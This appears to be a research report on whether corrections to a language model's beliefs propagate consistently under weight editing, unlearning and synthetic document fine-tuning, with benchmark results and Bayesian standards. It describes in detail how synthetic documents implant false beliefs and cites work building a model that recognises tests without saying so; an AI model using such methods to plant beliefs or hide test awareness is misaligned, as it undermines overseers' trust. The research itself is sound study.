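# Do corrected beliefs propagate consistently when a language model is edited, steered, fine-tuned or argued with?

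## What counts as correcting a model's belief

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes, for every token (a word or piece of a word), the probability that it comes next. In an example from *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), a good model given the prompt "New Orleans is in" assigns a high probability to "Louisiana" and a very low one to "aardvark". The model computes these probabilities using billions of stored numbers called weights. Developers set the weights in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a vast body of text. In post-training, instruction examples and reinforcement learning (training on rewards for good outputs) teach it to answer questions and carry out tasks. As the model processes a text, it also computes intermediate numbers called activations, which, unlike the weights, are not kept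 after the run.

Most of what a model can state about the world comes from pretraining, and some of it is false or out of date. Retraining from scratch for every error would cost too much, so researchers look for ways to change one answer in a finished model. With several of their methods, the model gives the new answer when asked, but it is harder to get the related answers right. If a model is corrected to say that the footballer Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami, it should also stop saying that he plays in the league of his former club, Paris Saint-Germain, and probably stop saying that he lives in France. It should still give the same birthplace, and it should still name Inter Miami after a user has insisted that this is wrong.

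### Belief and credence

Philosophers and computer scientists dispute whether language models have beliefs. Experimenters mostly avoid the dispute by using "belief" to mean a disposition to answer, reason and act as if a claim were true. In *Shallow Beliefs*, for example, Jose and Stastny (2026) write that a model trained on documents that assert a proposition "behaves as if it believes the proposition". *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) treats attributing beliefs purely as a way to predict a model's output, and notes that a sceptic could accept every such attribution and still deny that the model believes anything.

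A disposition can be shallow or deep, and a model that only repeats a sentence on request has the shallowest kind. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) measures "belief depth" by three criteria. First, the model should use the claim in tasks that concern it only indirectly. For example, a model that believes cakes bake at 450°F should use that temperature when it writes code for a smart oven. Second, the model should keep to the claim under scrutiny and counter-argument. Third, its activations on the claim should resemble its activations on statements it already represents as true.

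To check the last of these, researchers use a probe, a simple classifier that estimates whether a model represents a statement as true by reading only the model's activations, not the statement itself. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to judging from a brain scan whether someone accepts a claim. They look inside the model partly because paying for accurate forecasts, a standard way to elicit honest opinions from people, makes no sense for a program that can't receive money. But a probe can detect something other than what the model represents as true, so they set four conditions, each a matter of degree, for calling an internal pattern belief-like: it should be accurate where the model has had good evidence, coherent across related claims, uniform across subjects, and in use, meaning that the model's outputs depend on it.

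Beliefs also vary in strength. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* defines a credence as a degree of belief, so someone who is 80% confident of a claim has a credence of 0.8 in it. It is not obvious how to measure this in a language model. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that a model can express 80% confidence about the title of Beyoncé's latest album in two ways. It can give the title a probability of 0.8, or it can be certain to output the title followed by a remark that it is 80% sure. Raising the title's probability to 0.95 may leave the remark unchanged. Hase and colleagues could not say which of the two expresses a model's credences after post-training, so an experiment that measures only one can give a wrong estimate of how much a correction changed the belief.

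### The target and its surroundings

The target belief is the one claim that an intervention sets out to change. Researchers usually write it as a triplet of subject, relation and object, such as (Messi, team, Inter Miami). *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) defines the ripple effects of an edit as the other facts that the model has to add, alter or delete for its knowledge to match the world after the edit. Giving the musician Prince a new sibling would change only a few family facts, while moving Rome from Italy to France would change the country of the Colosseum, the language spoken in the city and much else. Cohen and colleagues expect edits to famous subjects to have more ripple effects.

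Collateral change is the opposite failure, a change in claims that should have stayed the same. When a model learns that Prince had another sibling, Tyka Nelson should still be his sister and his mother should still be the same person. Editing researchers have long tested for some of this. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) sets out the usual three criteria: reliability (the model gives the new answer), generality (it does so when the question is reworded) and locality (its answers to unrelated questions do not change). Generality in this sense is much weaker than what Slocum and colleagues require, since it covers paraphrases of the edited fact but not its consequences. A method could meet all three criteria and still produce none of the ripple effects. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) therefore adds tests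 of what an edit logically entails.

Locality tests check only facts that someone chose in advance, so a clean score doesn't rule out damage to other facts. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) instead looks for damage among correctly stored facts with no prespecified connection to the update.

Reversion is the return of the old belief, either when the intervention stops or after further training. A target belief may be new to the model, or it may contradict what the model already holds. This report calls the first case insertion and the second override; Cohen and colleagues call them injecting and modifying a fact. The same fact can be an insertion for one model and an override for another. Jose and Stastny extend the distinction from single facts to associations between ideas, and argue that training on documents steers a model far more predictably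 when it inserts an association than when it overrides one.

### Four ways to intervene

Weight editing makes a small computed change to selected weights, meant to replace one stored fact with another. An edit typically makes a single substitution, such as changing the baking temperature for cakes from 350°F to 450°F. Because the change is in the weights, it is present in every later conversation until someone alters them again.

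Activation steering leaves the weights unchanged and adds a vector to the activations while the model runs. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) describes the common method, which is to run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts and subtract the average activation on one set from the average on the other. The difference gives a direction *d*, and steering changes the activation *v* to *v + m·d*, where *m* sets the strength. Once the operator stops adding the vector, the model computes as it did before.

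Fine-tuning trains the finished model further on new examples. Like weight editing, it changes the weights, and the change lasts at least until the next round of training. The most relevant variant here is synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). Another model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and papers set in a world where the target belief is true, and developers train the model on these much as they would on ordinary pretraining text. The documents can include background, reasons and implications that do not fit in a one-line substitution.

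In-context persuasion changes only the prompt or the conversation. A user or developer supplies a statement, evidence or an argument, and the model's answers shift in response. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that each new conversation starts from the same state, with no memory of earlier prompts. A developer who wants the correction to persist therefore has to supply the text again each time.

### Two kinds of consequence

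If A is B's sibling, then B is A's sibling, so a model that accepts one claim and rejects the other is inconsistent. Cohen and colleagues build many of their tests from such rules. For example, location is transitive, so anything in a city is also in the country that contains the city. Logical consequences make convenient test items because the right answer follows from the edit and related facts.

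A correction can also make other facts more or less likely without settling them. Learning that someone went to a different school, for example, makes some occupations likelier and others less likely. Hase and colleagues give the example of a newly discovered animal that turns out to be a vertebrate. This should change a model's credence that the animal is venomous, but few people could say by how much, and experts might reasonably disagree. A test that only marks answers right or wrong misses most of these effects, because the correct response is a change in probability.

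### Two standards of consistency

Philosophers and logicians have developed two main standards for revising beliefs. The standard for all-or-nothing beliefs is the AGM model, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes it as three operations on a set of sentences. Expansion adds a sentence and removes nothing. Contraction removes a sentence, along with enough others that the remainder no longer implies it. Revision adds a sentence while keeping the set consistent, by first contracting by the new sentence's negation and then expanding. Throughout, the believer should give up as little as possible.

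Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, adapt a textbook example. Suppose someone believes that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and that the two are compatriots. It seems to follow that Massaguassú is in Portugal. If the person then learns that it is in Brazil, they must give up a belief about John's birthplace, Pedro's birthplace, or the two being compatriots. Consistency alone does not determine which. AGM theorists choose by ranking beliefs by entrenchment, so that a law of nature, for example, is kept over a stray report, but the believer has to supply the ranking. AGM also assumes a perfect reasoner who accepts everything that follows from their beliefs, which no person or program does.

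The other standard, Bayesian epistemology, is much older and uses credences, or degrees of belief. Its first norm is that credences obey the rules of probability, so a credence of 0.75 in a claim requires 0.25 in its negation. Its second norm, conditionalization, is that a reasoner who receives new evidence drops the credence in every possibility the evidence rules out to zero and scales up the rest in proportion until they sum to 1. But evidence often makes a claim more probable without making it certain. For that case the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a generalization, now standard, in which the reasoner raises the credence in the claim to some value below 1 and holds fixed the credences conditional on the claim and on its negation.

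A small example shows what this demands. It borrows its structure from Hase and colleagues, who built an artificial world in which a person's place of education makes certain occupations likelier. Suppose that a woman attended either school A or school B, that 70% of A's graduates and 10% of B's are architects, and that a model has a credence of 0.02 in B and so 0.98 in A. Its credence that she is an architect should be the average of the two rates, weighted by the credence in each school:

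P(architect) = 0.70 × P(A) + 0.10 × P(B)

Before the correction: 0.70 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.02 ≈ 0.69

Now someone corrects the model, and its credence in B rises to 0.95.

After the correction: 0.70 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.13

A model that changes its belief about the school but keeps its credence in "architect" at 0.69 has not propagated the correction. Given these two rates, 0.69 is consistent only with a credence of about 0.98 in school A. The model gives the new answer when asked about the school and the old one when asked about the job. Dropping "architect" to zero would also be a mistake, since one in ten of B's graduates is an architect.

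The two standards can differ here. If "she is an architect" were a plain belief, AGM would permit the model to keep it, because an architect could have gone to school B. Only the Bayesian standard requires the drop in probability. Hase and colleagues use it as their gold standard, and it is the more useful of the two for probabilistic consequences.

It works neatly in the example because the rates are known and there are only two schools. Real corrections are seldom this simple. Hase and colleagues ask whether a model that learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots should conclude that both are American, both are Canadian, or both are something else. It is similarly unclear what the Apollo astronauts would have brought back if the moon were made of cheese. No agreed method yields the right credences in such cases, so a strange answer may mean that the model failed to propagate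 the change, or it may fit a possible world that the experimenters did not have in mind. Slocum and colleagues reduce the problem by writing a several-paragraph description of the altered world before they train a model on it.

Many of these experiments also introduce errors instead of correcting them. Hase and colleagues note that almost all evaluations of editing turn true answers into false ones. Earlier work had found that inserting a falsehood is easier than correcting a mistake, so a high success rate at inserting falsehoods may overstate how well the same method would correct errors.

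Four questions apply to each method, whichever way the experiment runs:

1. Does the change reach the consequences? In the example, the credence in "architect" should fall to about 0.13.
2. Does it spare unrelated claims? The woman's birthplace should stay the same, and so should the schools of A's other graduates.
3. Does it survive challenge? The model should still name school B when a user objects without offering new evidence, or when it reasons at greater length. Good evidence for school A is another matter, and a model that ignored it would fail the Bayesian standard.
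4. Does it last? The new belief may go when the vector or the prompt does, and a change to the weights has to survive whatever the developers train the model on next. Jose and Stastny add a stricter version of this test: whether the belief shapes what the model learns from that later training.

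## The view that weight editing changes an answer and not a belief

To edit a model's weights, an operator supplies only a triplet, such as (Messi, team, Inter Miami), and the edited model then completes "Lionel Messi plays for" with the new club. On one view, this gives the model a new answer to one question but not a new belief, because most of the answers that depend on the new one either stay the same or become wrong. The argument for this view draws on how the methods work and on tests of edited models.

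### How locate-and-edit methods work

The best-known methods locate where a model retrieves a fact and then change the weights there. Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced ROME (2022) and MEMIT (2023), the two methods that most later work builds on.

They found the place by causal tracing. A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer adds two things to every token's activations: the output of an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Causal tracing, as Park and Jo (2026) describe it in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compares three runs of the model. The first uses an ordinary prompt and records the activations. The second adds random noise to the subject's tokens, which usually stops the model from giving the right answer. The third keeps the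 noise but restores the recorded activations at one token, across a few adjacent layers. If the right answer becomes likely again, those activations carry information the model needs for the fact.

MLPs have their largest effect in the early-to-middle layers, at the last token of the subject. Park and Jo found the same location in diffusion language models, which learn to fill in masked words instead of predicting the next one, so it does not seem to depend on one training method.

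Each MLP ends in a weight matrix *W*. Meng and colleagues treat it as a memory that maps keys to values. The key *k* is the vector that enters the matrix at the subject's last token, and it encodes the subject. The value *v = Wk* is the vector that comes out, and it encodes a relation and an object that go with that subject. An edit keeps the key and replaces the value. To find the new value *v\**, the method adds a vector to *v* and adjusts it by gradient descent until the model gives the new object a high probability after the prompt. It then looks for a change Δ to the matrix such that

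(W + Δ)k = v\*

Many changes would satisfy this equation. ROME uses the one that disturbs the outputs for other keys least, on average over a large sample of text:

Δ = (v\* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Here *C* is a matrix that summarizes the keys the model produces on that sample. Multiplying Δ by *k* cancels the fraction and leaves *v\* − Wk*, the difference between the new value and the old. Because Δ is one column vector times one row vector, it has rank one and can change the output only along the line from the old value to the new.

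MEMIT spreads the change over several neighbouring layers and solves for many facts at once. AlphaEdit (Fang and colleagues, 2025), which Slocum and colleagues compared with prompting and SDF on the same false facts, adds a safeguard for stored knowledge. It collects the keys of facts that should stay the same into a matrix *K₀* and projects the update Δ onto directions orthogonal to those keys. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, write the resulting condition as ΔK₀ = 0, which means that the edited matrix returns exactly the old value for every protected key.

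### Why related facts can stay the same

The formula for ROME also gives the effect of an edit on any other key *k′*:

Δk′ = (v\* − Wk) × (kᵀC⁻¹k′) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The fraction on the right measures the overlap between the two keys. If it is zero, the edit does nothing to the second fact. If it is 0.1, the value for the second fact moves by a tenth of the change required for the edited fact, in the same direction, towards Inter Miami or whatever the new object is. The calculation does not include the right answer to the second question, so overlap between keys can spread the edit without making it spread correctly.

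In an example from Cohen and colleagues, an edit gives Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The edit changes what the matrix returns for Prince's key. A question about Carminowe's siblings has a different subject and so uses a different key. Unless the two keys overlap, the matrix still returns the old value for Carminowe, although his siblings should now include Prince. AlphaEdit could guarantee this failure, since its update could not change the value returned for Carminowe's key if that key were in the protected set.

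The key encodes the subject and not the relation, so a question about Messi's league produces much the same key as a question about his team, and the new value does reach the later layers. But the method selects that value only because it yields "Inter Miami" after a prompt about the team, so it may not yield the right league.

Park and Jo's experiments show that an edit can depend closely on the situation it was optimised for. A diffusion model produces a long answer in stages, and at the intermediate stages some words are filled in while others are still masked. When Park and Jo optimised edits only for the fully masked answer, editing worked for one-token answers and got worse as answers grew longer. Optimising for the partly filled stages as well recovered much of the lost performance.

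An edit could still change the model's answers about related facts. For example, a model could retrieve "Inter Miami" in one layer and look up the club's league in a later one, so the correction would propagate without any further edit. We need experiments to find out how often this happens.

### RippleEdits

Cohen and colleagues published the first broad test, a benchmark called RippleEdits, in 2023. It uses six criteria to check facts within two steps of the edited one. The table shows each criterion for the edit that makes Carminowe a sibling of Prince.

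| Criterion | Correct result after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Carminowe's sibling is Prince |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, include Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson, Prince's full name, has the same new sibling |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sister |
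| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same person as before |

The abstract puts the benchmark at 5,000 edits, but the paper's breakdown lists 4,000. Of these, 2,000 are real facts that had recently been added to Wikidata, a public database of facts. The other 2,000 are false, half about randomly chosen subjects and half about popular ones. Cohen and colleagues wrote logical rules by hand for 54 relations and used them to generate about 19 to 27 test questions per edit.

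They tested ROME, MEMIT and an earlier method, MEND, which trains a separate network to turn gradients into local edits. The models ranged from GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters, or weights) to GPT-NeoX (20 billion). They scored only successful edits, and only test questions whose underlying facts the model had given correctly before the edit. A low score therefore can't come from a failed edit or, for the most part, from missing knowledge.

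Average accuracy for the three methods was still only between 38% and 66%. Accuracy on aliases was at least 86.8% in every setting. Accuracy on logical generalization was much lower and varied widely. With ROME on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, it was 53.8% for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. This fits the expectation that edits to popular subjects have more consequences. No method was best throughout. On GPT-2, MEND did better than ROME and MEMIT at logical generalization but much worse at combining the new fact with others.

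The errors only partly fit the view that an old belief survives intact behind a new answer. For each of three models, Cohen and colleagues examined 200 questions that the model got wrong after a ROME edit. LLaMA, with 7 billion parameters, gave the old answer in only 20.5% of these cases, something like "unknown" in 45%, and a wrong object or unrelated text in 34.5%. The edit had usually affected the related fact but left the model without a good answer about it.

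Cohen and colleagues got their best results without changing any weights. They put the new fact at the start of the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", and then asked the test question. On average this beat ROME by 29 points on LLaMA and by more than 10 on GPT-NeoX. GPT-3, whose weights they could not edit, scored between 78% and 90% with the prompt. It still did badly on logical generalization, scoring 31% for popular subjects, partly because it often declined to answer.

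They did not test why the prompt did better, but the mechanism may explain it. A ROME edit takes effect only when the model produces a key similar to the edited one. A sentence in the prompt is available to attention at every later token, whatever the question's subject, so the model can combine it with other facts as it works out the answer. An experiment by Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025) in *ChainEdit* gives this some support. They edited Llama-3-8B with a variant of MEMIT, then added to each test question the intermediate fact it relied on. Accuracy on composition rose from 33.2% to 68.4%. Logical generalization rose only from 19.3% to 33.1%, so having the facts in the prompt does not fully make up for a missing inference.

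The problem that RippleEdits measured was still present in 2025 in models of similar size. Before adding their own method, Dong and colleagues measured logical generalization of between 16.5% and 23.7% with four editing methods on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Cohen and colleagues found that ROME did better on larger models, but the largest model in the fact-editing experiments described here has 20 billion parameters, so it is still unknown how weight edits behave in much larger ones.

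### A world with known probabilities

RippleEdits marks each answer right or wrong, so it can't measure probabilistic consequences. Hase and colleagues built their artificial world to measure them. They took people, places and relations from Wikidata but decided which relations depend on which. They chose five pairs of dependent relations, including school and occupation, and birthplace and citizenship. They used these dependencies to generate 204 million tokens of text, containing 100,000 true facts and some noise, and trained an 83-million-parameter model on it from scratch.

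Because they controlled the text, they could also fit a Bayesian model to the same sentences and calculate what an ideal reasoner should believe after reading them. For a person's occupation, this is the weighted average from the architect example, taken over every school the person might have attended. They represented an edit by giving the Bayesian model more observations of the new fact, either 1,000 or as many as it takes to raise the fact's probability to at least 0.95. This gives an exact target for every dependent fact.

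Hase and colleagues edited the language model with rank-one LoRA, which adds a rank-one change to the same MLP matrices that ROME modifies but finds that change by ordinary gradient descent. Other researchers had found this method competitive with ROME. The most informative cases are those in which the edit should change the most likely answer to a dependent question. The table gives the share of answers that agreed with the Bayesian model.

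| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| Dependent fact about the same person | 97% | 1% |
| Edited relation, another person | 91% | 90% |
| Dependent relation, another person | 98% | 98% |

The edits succeeded every time and hardly changed the model's answers about other people, so they did very well on the usual tests of success and locality, but the edited model almost never gave the right answer about facts that depended on the edit. For example, one edit changed Grace Stone Coates's school to San Salvador University. In the artificial world, this makes her most likely occupation "politician" instead of "Hollywood producer", but the edited model did not switch. On average across such cases, the gap between the model's probability for a dependent fact and the correct probability widened from 0.34 to 0.59. The model also failed to connect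 the edited sentence with the same sentence followed by "is true".

This is the cleanest evidence for the view, but it comes from a very small model. Hase and colleagues note that their model lacks some basic logical abilities that larger models have, and that a larger one might propagate edits better. Even before the edit, it had not learned what "and", "or" and "not" mean, so its logical errors afterwards are weak evidence about editing. The 1% is open to a similar doubt. The model could have memorised each person's occupation from the training text as a separate fact. If it did, it may never have used the link between school and occupation, in which case no edit could have propagated through it. Hase and colleagues also ask whether language models have editable beliefs at all.

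### What predicts where an edit spreads

Some edits do propagate, and two measures computed before the edit give an idea of which. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, proposed GradSim. For each of two facts, they calculate the gradient, the direction in weight space that would most increase the probability of the fact's answer. GradSim is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

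GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(answer x | question x), ∇P(answer y | question y))

A small step along one fact's gradient changes the probability of another answer roughly in proportion to how closely the two gradients align. GradSim measures this alignment. After ROME and MEMIT edits on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2-7B, its correlation with success on related facts reached 0.85.

But this similarity concerns where a model stores facts, and facts stored together need not support one another. Qin and colleagues changed the actor Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship to Syrian and then asked the model to complete "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of". It answered "Syria", which contradicts the edit. The original and negated sentences had very similar gradients, so an edit that made "Syria" more likely after one also made it more likely after the other. The model also tended to answer "Syria" when asked which language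 he speaks, where "Arabic" would have been right. By contrast, in Baichuan, a model trained on Chinese and English, gradients for the same fact in the two languages had almost no similarity, and edits made in one language seldom carried over to the other, although the fact should hold in both.

Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, measure similarity with less computation and without gradients. Their method, CLaRE, calculates the cosine between two facts' activations at the subject's last token, in the last of the layers identified by causal tracing. They tested it with five editing methods on three models, comparing each score with how far an unedited fact's outputs moved after an edit. The rank correlations were between 0.70 and 0.92, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for GradSim.

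The two measures were built to predict different things, so the comparison is less one-sided than it looks. CLaRE predicts how large a change will be, not whether it will be correct, so a high score can mean useful propagation or damage. Baser and colleagues mostly treat a high score as a warning. In GPT-J, Kate Winslet's British citizenship scored above 0.7 with 1,257 other facts in their collection of 11,427, and in one large cluster of similar facts, most of the links were between facts about different subjects. So editing one celebrity's nationality could disturb facts about people with no connection to that celebrity. Both measures rest on correlations, and neither group of researchers established that the overlap causes the spread.

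Huang and colleagues found a pattern that fits the formula for ROME. They applied five editing methods to GPT-J and, for each edit, tested a set of facts that should change and a set that should not. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should change did so correctly, and the edit broke 64.7% of the facts that should not. This damage rose steadily as the keys of those facts came closer to the edited key. Correct propagation also rose at first, but it fell again when the keys were very close and the facts needed different new answers, which a single push in one direction cannot produce.

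In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) tested whether side effects stay near their source in unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model instead of replacing it. They started from 584 topics connected with biological weapons, found Wikipedia articles at increasing distances in meaning from each topic, and generated more than 350,000 multiple-choice questions from the articles. They then tested Llama-3-8B after each of eight unlearning methods.

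All eight methods reduced accuracy most on topics close to the target, and with nearly all of them accuracy recovered with distance. With one method the recovery was smooth, while with two others accuracy stayed low even on remote topics. Rinberg and colleagues tried two of the methods on other model families and got almost the same curves, so the pattern seems to depend more on the method than on the model.

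These curves average over thousands of questions and are compatible with the scattered links that Baser and colleagues found between individual facts. Rinberg and colleagues also report that the models lost far more accuracy on the original test questions than on new questions about the same topics. They take this as a sign that current methods suppress particular wordings more than the underlying concepts. Their interpretation resembles the view that weight editing changes an answer and not a belief, although they used different methods and studied removing knowledge instead of replacing it.

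### Editing the consequences as well

Defenders of weight editing can accept all of these results and still argue that if changing one fact leaves its consequences out of date, the operator should work out those consequences and edit them too. Dong and colleagues built ChainEdit on this idea.

They first searched Wikidata for candidate rules. For example, people's nationality often matches the country where they were born, so the path from person to birthplace to country is a candidate rule for nationality. The search produced 3,120 candidates, and they kept the about 180 that a language model rated "True" or "Usually True".

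Suppose that a model has Rose as Alice's mother, and the operator changes Alice's father to Carol. (The names are theirs.) ChainEdit proceeds as follows:

1. It finds a rule that mentions fathers: a person's mother is the spouse of that person's father.
2. It asks the model to complete "The spouse of Carol is", and the model answers "Mary".
3. It forms a new fact, that Alice's mother is Mary.
4. It edits both facts into the weights together, using an existing method such as MEMIT.

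Adding ChainEdit to MEMIT raised logical generalization on Llama-3-8B from 18.6% to 58.7%. Dong and colleagues also repeated the test using only questions whose intermediate facts the model already had right. MEMIT alone scored 19.5%, and MEMIT with ChainEdit scored 71.0%. Missing knowledge therefore does not explain the ordinary edit's low score, since the model usually failed to combine the new fact with the facts it already had.

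The repair lowered the rate of successful MEMIT edits from 99.8% to 90.0%, because several edits about one subject share a key and conflict over its value. The MEMIT variant designed to avoid this conflict brought the rate back to 98.2%. Rules can also be ambiguous. If Alice and Carol become siblings, they should have the same father, but the rule does not settle whether Alice takes Carol's father or Carol takes Alice's. Either could be right, depending on who adopted whom. ChainEdit can store both options, but someone else has to choose between them, much as AGM leaves the believer to rank beliefs by entrenchment.

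Huang and colleagues start from the same idea but plan the edits jointly. Their method, Joint Neighborhood Optimization (JNO), assembles a list of facts that should change along with the edit and another of facts that should not. It then chooses new values *v* for all the changing facts by minimising one sum:

Σ −log P(new objectᵢ | vᵢ) + α Σ (1 + dᵢ)‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖² + β Σ sᵢⱼ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖²

The first term rewards values that produce the right new answers. The second penalises large changes, more heavily when a fact's key is close to that of a protected fact, as measured by *dᵢ*. The third penalises very different values for facts with similar keys, because a single matrix cannot easily map nearly identical keys to distant values. Its weight *sᵢⱼ* grows as the keys get closer. The constants α and β set the balance between the terms. Before changing the weights, JNO checks whether the planned values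 would produce the intended answers, and it rejects the edit if too many would not. It applies accepted edits using AlphaEdit's projection.

Huang and colleagues compared JNO with nine other methods on 839 RippleEdits requests, giving every method the same lists of related facts. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, JNO scored 72.1% on logical generalization, against 63.1% for the best rival. It scored 58.2% against 49.3% on composition, and 72.4% against 58.7% on relation specificity. But only 96.2% of its edits succeeded, about three points below the best rival.

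Despite these gains, the edited model still got more than four in ten composition questions wrong. Part of the improvement came from refusing edits. JNO rejected 3.7% of requests, and when Huang and colleagues made it carry out every one, logical generalization was 66.4%, only about three points above the best rival. Refusing edits probably helped because a bad edit stays in the weights and harms later edits. JNO did not gain simply by dropping hard questions, since the scores included refused requests.

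### Does a list of consequences count as propagation?

There is a good case that an edit can change a belief even when someone planned its consequences. If a belief is only a disposition, how it came about should not matter. AGM likewise describes which sentences should be in the revised set, regardless of who puts them there. ChainEdit even leaves some of the work to the model, which supplies the name of Carol's spouse. If the edited model gives the right answers about Alice's father, her mother and everything else that follows, it would be odd to object that somebody planned those answers.

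Cohen and colleagues' example of moving Rome to France affects more facts than anyone could list, and Dong and colleagues warn that the number of edits may grow exponentially as the set of rules expands. It therefore matters what happens to the consequences left off the list. Dong and colleagues' results on Llama-3-8B give some indication. ChainEdit's rules target the relations in RippleEdits and are aimed at logical generalization, which rose by 40 to 46 points across the four editing methods. Composition, which the rules do not target, rose by only 3 to 14 points. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a finite list cannot guarantee correct answers about facts outside it, and they suggest a stricter test that withholds some consequences from the editor.

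A list also leaves the connection between facts outside the model. After the edit, the weights contain a father for Alice and, separately, a mother. Suppose that Carol later remarries. If the operator enters this through ChainEdit, the rule applies again and Alice's mother changes. If the model learns of the marriage from a prompt or from ordinary training, no rule applies, and the model may go on naming Mary. (Whether it should depends on whether the rule was a good one in the first place, since remarriage does not change who anyone's mother is.)

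That last problem is general. ChainEdit accepts rules that are only usually true and writes their conclusions into the weights as plain facts. Someone born in a country usually has its nationality, so a corrected birthplace should raise the credence in that nationality without making it certain. A list of replacement facts can't express a partial change in credence, such as the one the architect example calls for.

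The repairs show that weight edits can make a model's answers agree over a larger set of facts, which may be enough for a narrow correction with few consequences. A fair test of a wider correction would use consequences that neither the operator nor the rules had supplied, and would score probabilities as well as answers. Other repairs might do better on such a test than listing consequences does. Huang and colleagues mention PropMEND, which trains the editor itself to produce updates that propagate, so that the operator does not have to spell out each consequence.

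## The view that training on documents can produce belief

A weight edit works from a single statement, but a model learns its original beliefs from many documents. In pretraining, the baking temperature for cakes may appear in recipes, cookery forums and oven manuals, usually alongside other facts that agree with it. Some researchers infer that a correction will act like a belief if the model learns it in a similar way. Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) tries this by training an existing model on generated documents that present the correction as true. After testing SDF, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) concluded that "genuine belief modification is tractable", and called the method a partial success.

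Machine-written documents seem able to replace real ones in training. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) collected real articles about events after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its pretraining text ends. They also generated synthetic documents about true events from the same period. When trained on equal numbers of tokens, the model learned the events about as well from the synthetic documents as from the real ones.

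### From a described world to a changed model

The operator first describes a world in which the target belief is true. This description, which Wang and colleagues call the universe context, includes details that a triplet leaves unspecified. For example, if the target belief is that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the operator can specify whether the Earth's year has a different length.

A language model then reduces the description to a list of key facts. For each fact, it lists types of document that might mention it, then ideas for particular documents of each type, and finally writes the documents. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), which uses SDF to study models that recognise a test without mentioning it in their output, starts from 11 key facts, with 75 document types per fact and 40 ideas per type. That makes 33,000 ideas, and the generator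 writes between one and ten documents for each. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents per fact, about 20 million tokens, which cost roughly $80 to generate. For most facts, the new belief began to appear between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and less plausible facts needed more.

Finally, the generator criticises and rewrites each document. Wang and colleagues first reported that this greatly strengthened the belief. They later found that, because of a bug, the model that wrote the first drafts had not seen the universe context, so some drafts contradicted it. Once they fixed this, rewriting helped only modestly. Slocum and colleagues also found that consistency with the described world mattered much more than realism. It made no difference whether the documents cited real institutions, invented ones or none. A Bayesian reasoner would give more weight to a credible source, so in this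 respect the model does not learn as if it were weighing evidence.

Training uses the same objective as pretraining. For a document made up of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, the loss is

L = −Σ log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

and it is large when the model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next. Nobody asks the model about cakes or rewards it for answering 450°F. It gets better at predicting text from a world where cakes bake at 450°F, and its answers in conversation change as a by-product.

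A model trained only on documents about one topic tends to bring that topic up everywhere. After SDF on a false story about the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, a model might mention the drug when a user asks about careers in healthcare policy. To guard against this, Slocum and colleagues mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages from C4, a public collection. They also start every synthetic document with the same short string, called a document tag, and exclude the tag's tokens from the loss. The tag still serves as context for everything that follows, but the model does not learn to produce it.

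Most SDF runs also leave the original weights frozen and train a LoRA adapter. For a weight matrix *W*, the adapter consists of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, and the model computes with

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

where *r* is the rank of the change and α sets its scale. A common choice is *r* = 64 and α = 128. For a matrix with 8,000 rows and columns, this means training about 1 million numbers instead of 64 million.

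Slocum and colleagues found that a rank-one LoRA adapter did much worse than a rank-64 adapter after one pass through the documents but performed strongly after ten. Since ROME's update also has rank one, low rank alone probably does not explain why weight edits spread so poorly. The comparison is loose, because LoRA usually changes many matrices and ROME changes one.

### Why many kinds of document should help

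If the training text were thousands of paraphrases of the sentence "cakes bake at 450°F", the model could predict them all by giving "450" a high probability after words like "cake" and "bake", which is close to what a weight edit achieves. If the text includes an oven manual, a bakery's rules for avoiding burns and a lesson on why crusts brown, a change tied to one phrase lowers the loss on only a few of the documents, because their subjects and wordings differ. Training should favour a change that the model can use in all these settings, because it lowers the loss on many documents at once.

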